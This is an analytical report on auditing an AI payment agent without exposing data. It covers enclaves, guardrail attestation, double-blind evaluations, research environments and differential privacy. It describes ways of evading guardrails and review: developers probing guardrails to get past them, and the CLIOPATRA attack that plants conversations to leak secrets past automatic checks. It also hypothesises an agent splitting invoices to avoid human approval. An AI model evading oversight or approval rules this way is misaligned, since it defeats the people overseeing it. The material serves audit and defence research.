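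*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest that a guardrail ran while an agent was working. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and can block them. The developer puts an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program in an enclave, which measures both, and then loads its private agent into the wrapper. With each reply, the user can get a certificate that covers the guardrail's code and the hashes of the user's message and the reply. Anyone can use the certificate to check that the guardrail ran, without seeing how the agent works.

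In tests with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the enclave slowed the agent and its guardrails by 25 to 38 per cent. Jin and colleagues give the average as 34 per cent. Each certificate took another tenth of a second. The bank could use the same design with Rule A as the guardrail and get a certificate for every payment as it happens.

The certificate shows that the guardrail ran, not that it worked. One of the guardrails tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also keep testing an open-source guardrail until they find a way past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. In their tests, the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran on outside servers, so the enclave could attest that it had called those services but not how they handled the request.

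### The double-blind evaluations

In August 2026 two organisations tested a commercial AI model in an enclave that held confidential material from both sides. An evaluator usually has to send its test prompts to the developer, which might then train on them, or ask for a copy of the weights, which developers almost never hand over. Google DeepMind and the evaluators instead put both the prompts and the weights into an enclave on Google's cloud (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

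The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model about a year old. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software each side used to submit its material and approve the other's code.

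The technical report by Trask and colleagues, which AVERI staff co-wrote, discloses several gaps. Some of Google's code for running the model remained secret because replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, since each build uses a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the secret code and accepted the arrangement. But Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test, and the prompts had to be hidden from it. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud company has no reason to collude against its customer. The report gives no scores, so readers can assess the procedure but not what the evaluators learned about the model.

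*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot of the procedure, run by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for a confidential model and dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. The transfers and computing took 1 minute 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on the code and approving it. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in the 2026 evaluations. A regulator that audits the same bank every quarter could reuse the approved program and review only the changes.

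In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as measuring AI systems when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards and does not commit any regulator to accepting answers computed in an enclave.

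### From test prompts to agent logs

These pilots protected prompts and model weights, while MedPerf, a platform on which hospitals can test medical AI, protects patient records. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that it now runs in enclaves on Google's cloud, where developers can have their models tested on patient data without seeing the data or revealing their code. The hospital has little reason to alter its records, because the test doesn't evaluate the hospital. A bank that supplies its own log for an audit may have a reason to alter it, so the enclave must check the log against an earlier commitment, and the auditor needs outside evidence, such as other banks' receipts, that the log is complete.

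The assessment would also have to happen inside the enclave. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and assessed them themselves, which was harmless because the responses only answered AVERI's own prompts. The equivalent text in a bank's log contains clients' names and balances, so a program or a model would have to assess it. The enclave's host should be a company with no stake in the result.

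A judge makes the same mistakes inside an enclave as outside, so it would still raise thousands of false alarms. The bank and the regulator would have to agree in advance who may open flagged sessions and how many they may open.

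## What can go wrong with an enclave's guarantee

An attestation identifies the program that an enclave has loaded. It doesn't show that the program is sound, that nobody has attached equipment to the machine, or that anyone has compared the measurement with code they have read. An auditor who receives the answer "true: all 38,000 large payments had approval" has to take all three on trust.

### What an attestation leaves to trust

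Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, set out the assumptions behind AMD's version of the technology, which protects a whole virtual machine (a self-contained operating system on a shared computer). Much the same assumptions apply to Intel's version. With the auditor's own part added, there are five:

1. The chip maker built no back door into the chip and has kept its root signing keys secret.
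2. The firmware, the chip's built-in software, has no flaw that an attacker can exploit.
3. Whoever has physical custody of the machine doesn't tamper with it.
4. The program inside the enclave is correct and has no security holes.
5. Someone checks the certificate and rejects any measurement that doesn't match a program they have inspected.

Firmware has had security flaws before. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who combined several flaws in AMD's first chips of this type to extract the secret behind the attestation key, and could then forge attestations. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, in February 2025 Google found a weak hash in AMD's signature check for microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. An attacker could exploit it to load malicious microcode. An attestation includes the firmware's version, so an auditor can at least refuse machines that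 lack the latest fixes.

The fourth assumption concerns ordinary programming mistakes. Suppose a supplier's name is too long for the space the audit program reserves for it, and the overflow lets the supplier run its own code inside the enclave. The measurement would stay the same, because the chip took it when the program loaded. Asad and colleagues point out that even a program with a deliberate back door gets a valid attestation.

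Some information can leak even if all five assumptions hold, because the enclave shares parts of the processor with other software and the host can observe how long the enclave's operations take.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules, which are separate parts plugged into the circuit board. In 2025 two research teams attacked enclaves by placing a small device, called an interposer, between the modules and the board. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both attacks to the fact that identical data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. Someone who can't decrypt the memory can therefore still see when a value repeats at that address.

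In *TEE.fail*, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix recorded the memory traffic with equipment that cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). They extracted secret keys, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. An attacker with an attestation key can sign an attestation for a program that never ran in an enclave. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, so an attacker could run AI workloads without an enclave.

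The other attack, Battering RAM, makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location. Researchers at KU Leuven developed it with British colleagues, and the university says the team extracted sensitive data from protected servers with a module costing less than 50 euros. AMD responded to an earlier attack, BadRAM, by making its firmware check for duplicated addresses when a machine starts. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM can get past current defences.

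Both attacks require physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD designed their enclaves to resist attackers who control the surrounding software, and they don't promise to stop interposers. SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix for TEE.fail. Asad and colleagues defend the exclusion because an attacker needs both the running machine and special equipment. A repair would also be expensive. Sakurai says it would require new encryption hardware in the processor. Intel's older consumer chips resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued that design, partly because it was slow.

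The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that came after those of 2025. It combines an interposer with control of the server to feed old encrypted data back to an enclave. In principle, an audit program could then read an outdated count of violations as if it were current.

### When the operator owns the machine

A company that rents an enclave usually worries that the host will steal its data. In an audit, the bank already has the data, and the auditor worries that the bank will falsify the answer. If the enclave runs at a cloud company with no stake in the result, the people who could reach the memory modules have little reason to help the bank. If it runs in the bank's own data centre, the bank has physical access to the modules, and the price of the equipment needed to steal the attestation key would hardly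 deter it. With that key, the bank could sign a statement of "no unapproved payments" without altering its log or running the predicate.

Requiring the bank to use a cloud isn't enough, because an attestation doesn't show where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) describes how an operator could combine valid evidence from different machines. The bank could rent a cloud server, show the auditor evidence from that server, and run the enclave on a machine in its own basement.

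Rezabek and colleagues propose requiring a second signature, from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This is a separate security component, found in many servers, that records which software the machine started. The cloud company certifies its TPMs, and the auditor accepts the enclave's attestation only if it matches a TPM's record from the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues assume that cloud companies won't attack their own hardware, because the damage to their reputation would outweigh any gain. The scheme makes the cloud company's role explicit, but it also depends on the TPM working correctly. Sakurai notes that TPMs have had security flaws, including one that attackers could exploit without touching the machine.

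Sakurai's alternative, TEE Anchor, needs no TPM. Every chip has a unique identifier, and the organisation that guards the machine signs a certificate containing that identifier. The auditor compares it with the one in the attestation or in the chip maker's certificates. A certificate for the rented server won't match the machine in the basement. A key stolen from the basement machine won't help either, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's chip. In tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds that Rezabek and colleagues reported for a TPM's signature.

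With TEE Anchor, the auditor must also trust the endorsing organisation to guard its machines, buy untampered hardware and promptly revoke the certificates of machines it sells. Sakurai lists financial institutions among the possible endorsers. A bank could endorse its own machines to reassure customers about an outside attacker, but if the bank itself were under audit, its endorsement would give its regulator no assurance.

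Sakurai also compares three existing schemes:

- AMD can issue special attestation keys to cloud companies, which show that a machine belongs to a particular cloud. The scheme covers only AMD's chips.
- Intel lets any owner endorse its machines, but only those with Intel's chips.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Members may inspect a machine in person before a majority votes to add it. The auditor then relies on the group's checks instead of one company's word, but registration is slower and more expensive.

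These schemes give the auditor reason to believe that nobody with a motive to attack the machine can reach it, but none of them repairs the memory encryption.

### The breaches at Phala and NEAR AI

In November 2026 attackers got into two companies that run language models in enclaves, and neither breach involved an interposer. Both sell private inference, in which customers send encrypted prompts that only the attested software should be able to read.

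*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a test by the security company Dragos, whose researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login details for an empty cloud account, so if anyone used the details, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked. At least three providers showed signs of a breach. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many such providers, and its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three of them. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 of the services it lists, some only as a precaution.

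OpenRouter did not name the three, but it links to an incident report by Phala. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala was apparently one of them. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, and the attack also required breaking into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. Miller argues that a properly used enclave should have stopped the leak.

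There had been warnings before the November breach. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a review on Miller's website, found that every Phala model it checked started from a developer version of the software that let the operator log in remotely. The chip measured the script containing the login settings, so the attestation was accurate, and a customer who had read the script could have refused to send any prompts. This remote access may not have been the weakness behind the November breach. In June, Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) disclosed that an attacker had used a flaw in its management interface to add a malicious start-up script to some customers' protected machines. That script may have read their decrypted secrets.

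At NEAR AI, the flaw was inside the enclave. The company used SGLang, a free program for running language models. Miller reports that one of SGLang's administrative functions could run incoming data as code, and that NEAR AI had never set the password that protects it. A bug in NEAR AI's own proxy, the program that filters incoming requests, let an attacker reach the function from outside between 6 and 8 November.

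NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an attacker could have observed requests on one server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded the account details of about 100 users, and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that ran outside any enclave. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing keeps data from the operator and the host but does not protect against flaws in the software inside the enclave.

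A bank that used a language model to judge Rule C, on misstated fees, would need similar software in its enclave. The bank could give attackers fewer openings than a public service does by having the enclave accept connections only from the bank and the auditor, and shut down when the audit ends. But the model would still read invoices and messages written by outsiders.

### What volunteer reviewers caught and missed

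Private inference companies publish their code so that anyone can check it against the attestation. Volunteers and small firms do most of this checking. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala and NEAR AI, a 2025 review of a shared component, and of no bug bounty for that software.

The firm teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy shielded them from outside requests. It missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy, so it did not find a way to exploit this weakness.

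Reviewers also overlooked a flaw at Venice, a company that resells private inference. Each request includes the key that the enclave should use to encrypt its reply, but outside the encrypted part of the message, so an insider at Venice could substitute another key and read the reply. A researcher known as KTibow reported the flaw in November. Volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the same code four times since March.

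Professional review before launch can do better. Trail of Bits found several flaws that undermined the privacy of WhatsApp's enclave system, and Meta fixed them before release. A regulator that wants to rely on an enclave should therefore require a paid review of everything inside it and of the services that can reach it. The regulator should also decide who will check each new attestation, since the audit program and its components will change between quarters.

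### The cost of running a model in an enclave

Enclaves on current graphics processors slow a language model very little if engineers configure the software well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed, while some standard configurations lost 30 to 40 per cent. Training a model on eight processors was 10 to 13 per cent slower with the protection on.

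The calculations run at nearly full speed. The delay comes from encrypting every command to a graphics processor and all traffic between processors. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 separate commands, the protected system took 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the commands into one, the difference fell to 4 per cent.

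Speed is therefore not an objection to using enclaves for the bank's 1,000,000 sessions. If three graphics processors could check the sessions against Rule C within the quarter without enclaves, a 3 per cent loss of speed would add only two or three days. With a 40 per cent loss, the bank would need five processors instead of three. Newer processors that process many sessions at once should need far less time.

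The best results came from a different kind of work than the judge's, though. The judge reads a long session and writes a short verdict, and Asad and Grunseid found large performance losses for some work of this type, where processors exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading. A model small enough to run on one processor avoids that exchange. The benchmark didn't measure start-up or attestation, but an audit needs those only once or a few times a quarter.

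### What an auditor must believe

The answer from an enclave and the answer from a zero-knowledge proof depend on different assumptions:

| Assumption | Enclave's answer | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| The log is complete and its entries are true | needed | needed |
| The predicate expresses the duty | needed | needed |
| The cryptography is unbroken | hashes, signatures and encryption | hashes and the proof system |
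| The software has no relevant flaw | firmware and everything in the enclave | circuit or zkVM, compiler and verifier |
| Nobody kept a secret that allows forgery | chip maker's keys and the chip's own key | setup secret, in systems that have one |
| Nobody tampered with the machine | needed | not needed |

The last row matters most when the bank runs the audit on its own premises. With an enclave, the auditor has to trust that the bank hasn't tampered with its own hardware, even though the audit is meant to test the bank's honesty. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement by tampering with the machine. A flaw in the proof software could still let the bank forge a result, as the forged withdrawal at Payy showed, but the auditor can have that software examined before the quarter begins.

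## Trusted research environments and clean rooms

An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for needs to see one answer before choosing the next question. A trusted research environment allows this without releasing the records. Approved outsiders analyse the records in a controlled setting but cannot take them away, and staff check each result before it leaves. The protection comes mostly from people and procedures, so the auditor has to trust an institution instead of a chip maker or a proof system.

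### The Five Safes

Many British environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of work at the Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. According to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*, a range of health research environments adopted it in 2020. *The Five Safes*, a website about the framework, breaks a decision about access into five questions. For an audit of the bank's payment agent, they would work like this:

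- Safe projects: is this use of the data lawful, ethical and sensible? A check for misstated fees would qualify, but a search for clients who might want a loan would not.
- Safe people: will the users handle the data properly? The auditor's analysts would need training and could lose their access.
- Safe data: how much could the data themselves reveal? The bank would replace clients' names with codes.
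- Safe settings: does the facility prevent misuse and mistakes? Analysts would work on a system that blocks downloads.
- Safe outputs: do the results give anyone away? A trained checker would review each table before release.

Strict controls in one area can make up for weak ones in another. For example, analysts checking Rule B, which covers opening other clients' files, need codes that link each client's sessions, so the bank would need to restrict more tightly what they can view and copy.

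### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY is an open-source research environment for the records of family doctors in England. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford builds the software, and NHS England decides which projects may use it. Its designers don't rely on removing names, because someone could still find a celebrity's medical record by searching for details already in the news. They keep researchers away from the records altogether:

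1. The researcher writes and tests code on dummy data, which have the same structure as the real records but random contents.
2. Once the code runs without errors, the system sends it to the data centre that already holds the records and runs it there.
3. A public web page logs the run. Each line of OpenSAFELY's *Logs* gives the project, the user's name, the starting time and whether the run succeeded.
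4. The researcher views the resulting tables and graphs in a secure viewer called Airlock, removes anything risky and explains in a request what each file shows.
5. Two output checkers grade each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. A file leaves only when both approve it.

Researchers publish their code along with their results. If they abandon a project, they must publish the code within 12 months of running it on real records. An audit could use similar timing. If the bank could read the auditor's code during the quarter, it might adjust its agent to evade the test, but publishing the code later would still show clients what the auditor had asked. Published code can still contain mistakes, and *OpenSAFELY*, an academic paper on the platform, acknowledges that code review is optional for users.

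OpenSAFELY can run analyses across more than 58 million patients' records, according to the Bennett Institute's *Big data and better healthcare* (2026). OpenSAFELY (2026) reports that by spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used it for over 200 projects and more than 100 published outputs. As of January 2026, researchers could not access the records held by Optum, one of the two companies that store them, because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding. In February, the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced that researchers could for the first time apply to study topics other than COVID-19, at £25,000 per project.

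The output checkers are data scientists who have passed an exam in output checking. They see the results but not the records. Most checks take less than 30 minutes, and most requests get an answer within seven days, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with the monthly number rising from fewer than ten to more than 40.

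Researchers can see their results in Airlock before release, so an auditor wouldn't have to wait a week between questions. A chart of the bank's payments might show a sudden drop above 10,000 euros and a rise between 5,000 and 10,000. The auditor could then count how often one supplier received two payments on the same day, and discover the split invoices without opening a session. The auditor still wouldn't know why the agent split them.

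### Small-cell suppression

Output checkers look above all for small numbers. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* gives the example of a table with only one person aged 21 to 30, who has heart disease. Anyone who knows that this person is in the data learns the diagnosis. Deleting the row doesn't help if the total remains. With 51 cases overall and 10, 15 and 25 in the other age groups, a reader can recover the missing number:

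51 − 10 − 15 − 25 = 1

Two tables can also reveal information about a person when combined. If one reports heart disease in 8 of 20 people aged 21 to 30, and another reports it in 7 of 19 men of that age, a reader can work out that the group contains one woman and that she has heart disease.

OpenSAFELY therefore makes researchers delete every count of 7 or below, which is called small-cell suppression. It also asks them to round the remaining counts to the nearest 5 and recalculate the totals. The threshold used to be 5, but then a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7, because researchers had deleted anything lower. Now the smallest published count above zero is 10, which can mean anything from 8 to 12.

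Repeating a study with a small change can also expose people. If a researcher adds one diagnosis code and a count rises by two, those two patients have that code. The researcher may have to wait until enough patients have moved between practices to hide the difference. An auditor who refines a question step by step would often face this problem.

At the bank, these rules would remove the result the auditor came for, because "3 unapproved payments out of 38,000" contains a count below 8. But that count describes the bank's conduct and reveals little about any client unless the auditor breaks it down by branch or supplier. OpenSAFELY rarely allows exceptions. A regulator would need a standing rule that releases the total number of breaches unaltered and applies suppression to the breakdowns. It would also need checkers who don't work for the bank, because an employee could cite privacy to reject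 an embarrassing table.

### Commercial data clean rooms

A data clean room is a commercial service in which companies combine their data and see only the results of queries they have agreed to allow. A supermarket and a drinks company might use one to learn how many people who saw an advertisement later bought the drink. The software usually withholds results about groups below a minimum size.

The term "clean room" has no fixed technical meaning. Some clean rooms run in enclaves or add noise to results, while others use ordinary access controls and let the provider read everything. The companies using a clean room choose the permitted queries and the minimum group size, and they can change both by agreement. In a trusted research environment, someone has to approve the purpose and the people, and a trained person usually checks the output. A clean room may have none of these safeguards,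 and its customers rarely publish the queries they ran.

If the bank offered its regulator a clean room, the bank would probably decide which fields to load and which queries to permit. It could leave out the approval times, which would make it impossible to check Rule A, on human approval of large payments. The regulator would have to control those settings itself.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

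Researchers can use OpenSAFELY because the health service wants the research done. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, is meant to open data that companies would prefer to keep closed. Under Article 40(4), approved researchers studying risks to society, such as election interference, can obtain non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interests, protect the data, and request only what their study needs.

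The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides on each application. Ireland's regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). A regulator that approves an application sends the platform a formal request. The platform can then challenge the request or ask for amendments, which may lead to mediation, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

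The process opened in October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving. Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a conference talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

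In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for TikTok data was rejected. They wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and received the decision about 80 working days later. The application failed five of seven criteria, including data security and the justification for the data requested. The regulator also rejected their proof that they worked at universities, because the documents weren't in one of its official languages. They blame themselves for much of this and conclude that applicants need lawyers and security staff from the start.

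Eighty working days is 16 weeks, longer than the quarter that the bank's regulator wants to audit. The law was written for academic research, so its pace is weak evidence of how quickly a supervisor with its own powers could get data. But a legal right to data doesn't produce access by itself. The right now covers ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance.

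### How Anthropic Insights works

In 2026 Anthropic voluntarily let three outside groups design studies of how people use its Claude models, without showing them any conversations. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, which later gained much deeper access to the company. The Stanford and Oxford labs each studied about 250,000 conversations with the Claude.ai chatbot. METR studied about 250,000 sessions of Claude Code, a coding agent, which are more like the bank's log.

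All three used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the original system, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the pilot used it:

1. The researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point.
2. Claude reads each conversation in a random sample and answers the questions, with instructions to leave out private information. An ordinary program answers simple ones, such as the number of messages.
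3. The system counts the multiple-choice and numerical answers. It converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers into clusters.
4. It drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
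6. In the original design, a model then checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

The researcher receives the descriptions and counts. Tamkin and colleagues tested the original system on 19,476 invented conversations, and it placed 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When they checked its output for 5,000 real conversations, they found no clusters with private information. They did not rely on a formal guarantee such as differential privacy because it is hard to apply to free text, so the evidence for privacy comes from such tests.

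### The terms and limits of the pilot

Anthropic's agreements allowed it to review the research on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It had no other say in the findings, and the researchers could publish results that embarrassed it. The category of confidential information can be broad, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

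The groups first tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. They then revised the questions, and Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them. Anthropic ran the final versions on conversations from April and May 2026 and checked every cluster before sharing it. It altered or removed a small share:

| Study | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
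|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The clusters that Anthropic withheld or edited in Stanford's study were more than twice the average size, and it gave a brief reason each time. Anthropic shared most of what it found about misuse, but redacted descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Those redactions are sensible for public research, but an auditor testing the safeguards would need the redacted material most.

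The pilot excluded all business customers, meaning those on Team and Enterprise plans and those who connect their own software to Claude. The Claude Code sessions came only from individual users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. So none of the three studies would have covered the sessions of a bank that ran its payment agent on Claude.

The Stanford group found that people handed over consequential work, such as tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. In METR's early results, newer models appeared to save programmers more time. In August, METR and the Oxford group were still writing up their studies.

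### The Imperial College privacy audit

Anthropic also had outsiders test whether the released clusters could expose anyone. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters, a document describing the attacks it wanted to prevent, and $1,000 of Claude credits. In the two weeks it was given, the team could not identify a user or cause any of the other harms in the document.

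It did find one weakness. When many people use the same software tool with Claude, the cluster description can repeat distinctive phrases from that tool. The team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, because the link identifies no person or organisation. The company plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster, make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases, and try the team's method itself on future releases.

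Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a private tool would be revealed this way, because many unrelated users would have to be using it. But every client of the bank uses the same private agent. Descriptions of its sessions could repeat wording from the bank's prompts or fraud checks, and raising the minimum number of users would not prevent that.

### Questions nobody can check against the conversations

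The researchers had to settle their questions before they saw any results from real users. Anthropic's own staff usually refine such questions over several weeks, but repeating the privacy review for every version would have made the outside studies unworkable. WildChat was an imperfect substitute because its conversations are more casual. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed all the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused the misleading categories.

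Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody reads the conversations. Claude answers a question even when it doesn't apply to the conversation. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. If the bank's auditor asked what the agent had got wrong about the fee in each session, the model would report errors in sessions that had none, so the question needs an explicit "nothing wrong" option.

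Even with good questions, Anthropic advises against using the clusters to measure how common a problem is, and recommends multiple-choice questions for that instead. Its prompts encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly, so a description may sound worse than most of the conversations in the cluster. A second run on the same data would also produce different clusters. In the original tests, about 3 per cent of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description, but those tests covered only topics, not the judgements of a model's behaviour that an auditor mostly needs.

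It would help to let a vetted auditor compare the model's answers with a few hundred randomly chosen sessions.

The audited company's control over the process is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic chose the partners, ran the tool, paid for the runs and decided which clusters to release. It says it did not steer the studies towards flattering results, and nothing in the published record contradicts that. But the researchers could not independently confirm that the sample was random or that they had received every cluster. A bank under investigation would have more reason to interfere. Its auditor could guard against this with a commitment published before the random sampling and an enclave outside the bank's control.

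### CLIOPATRA

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) show in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the NeurIPS conference, that someone who can add conversations to the data may be able to extract another user's secrets from the cluster descriptions. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. They targeted 100 invented medical conversations, mixing them one at a time with about 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the targeted user's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases.

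The version of the attack that guesses only when confident identified the disease for up to 65 per cent of targets in a copy of Clio that used Qwen models, and nearly every guess was right. With Claude models, which Clio's prompts were written for, it identified the disease for 17 per cent of targets, and every guess was right. The attack succeeded less often in larger datasets. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it identified the disease for 2 per cent of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

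When Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's automatic privacy check on 163 clusters from which they had confidently extracted a disease, it flagged none. In a smaller test, they recovered made-up software access keys from 56 of 100 coding conversations. Those conversations asked the model to reproduce the key exactly, which made the attack easier.

Anthropic accepts that such an attack is possible but considers it far too difficult for what the attacker would gain. It assumes the attacker is an outsider who sees only what the company publishes, and so wouldn't know the researchers' questions or the sampling dates until the study was over. The planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic, end up in the right cluster, and get past automatic and human review. The company also argues that researchers could do little harm, because they never run the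 tool and staff review their questions.

Annamalai and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker. Now that outside researchers take part, they or people they know may know a study's design in advance and could plant conversations to match. The Imperial team did not test this scenario. Annamalai and colleagues also point to Anthropic's own reports of malicious actors sending Claude huge numbers of conversations. They developed a version of the attack whose cluster descriptions look innocent. Human reviewers might miss it, though the team did not test it on any. They think only a formal privacy guarantee would be enough.

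Random sampling is Anthropic's strongest defence, because an attack can work only if the sample includes the victim's conversation as well as those the attacker planted. If a study drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, the victim's conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of inclusion, however many others the attacker planted. An attacker targeting one person would usually fail, but one targeting thousands could expect a few of them to be in the sample, and Annamalai and colleagues' results suggest that some of those would be vulnerable.

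The bank could not rely on this defence. An audit that covers all 1,000,000 sessions includes the victim's, and everyone knows when the quarter begins and ends. Any supplier can also put text into the log by sending an invoice. The bank would have to keep the cluster descriptions inside the research environment, where only vetted analysts could read them, and release only checked counts.

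## Publishing statistics with differential privacy

Output checkers try to catch counts that expose someone when combined, but they can't know what other information a reader has. Differential privacy avoids this problem by adding random noise to each published number. This puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one record, whatever they already know. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the idea in 2006. According to NIST, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since used it.

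### The definition

A program M that uses random numbers satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two logs D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With δ = 0 and ε = 1, no result is more than e^ε ≈ 2.7 times as likely with a given session in the log as without it. Someone who initially thought the session was equally likely to be in the log or not could become at most 73 per cent sure either way after seeing the result. With ε = 0.1 the limit is about 52 per cent, and with ε = 10 it is 99.995 per cent, which guarantees almost no privacy.

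### Adding noise to a count

Suppose that last quarter, in one region, the payment agent asked for human approval in 4,200 sessions. The bank wants to publish that count with ε = 1. Adding or removing one session changes the count by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number x with the probability density

p(x) = (ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|)

If the bank publishes y, the noise was y − 4,200. Had one of those sessions been missing from the log, the noise would have been y − 4,199. The ratio of the two densities is

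e^(−ε|y − 4,200|) / e^(−ε|y − 4,199|) ≤ e^ε

because the distances from y to 4,200 and to 4,199 differ by at most 1. This holds for every y, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

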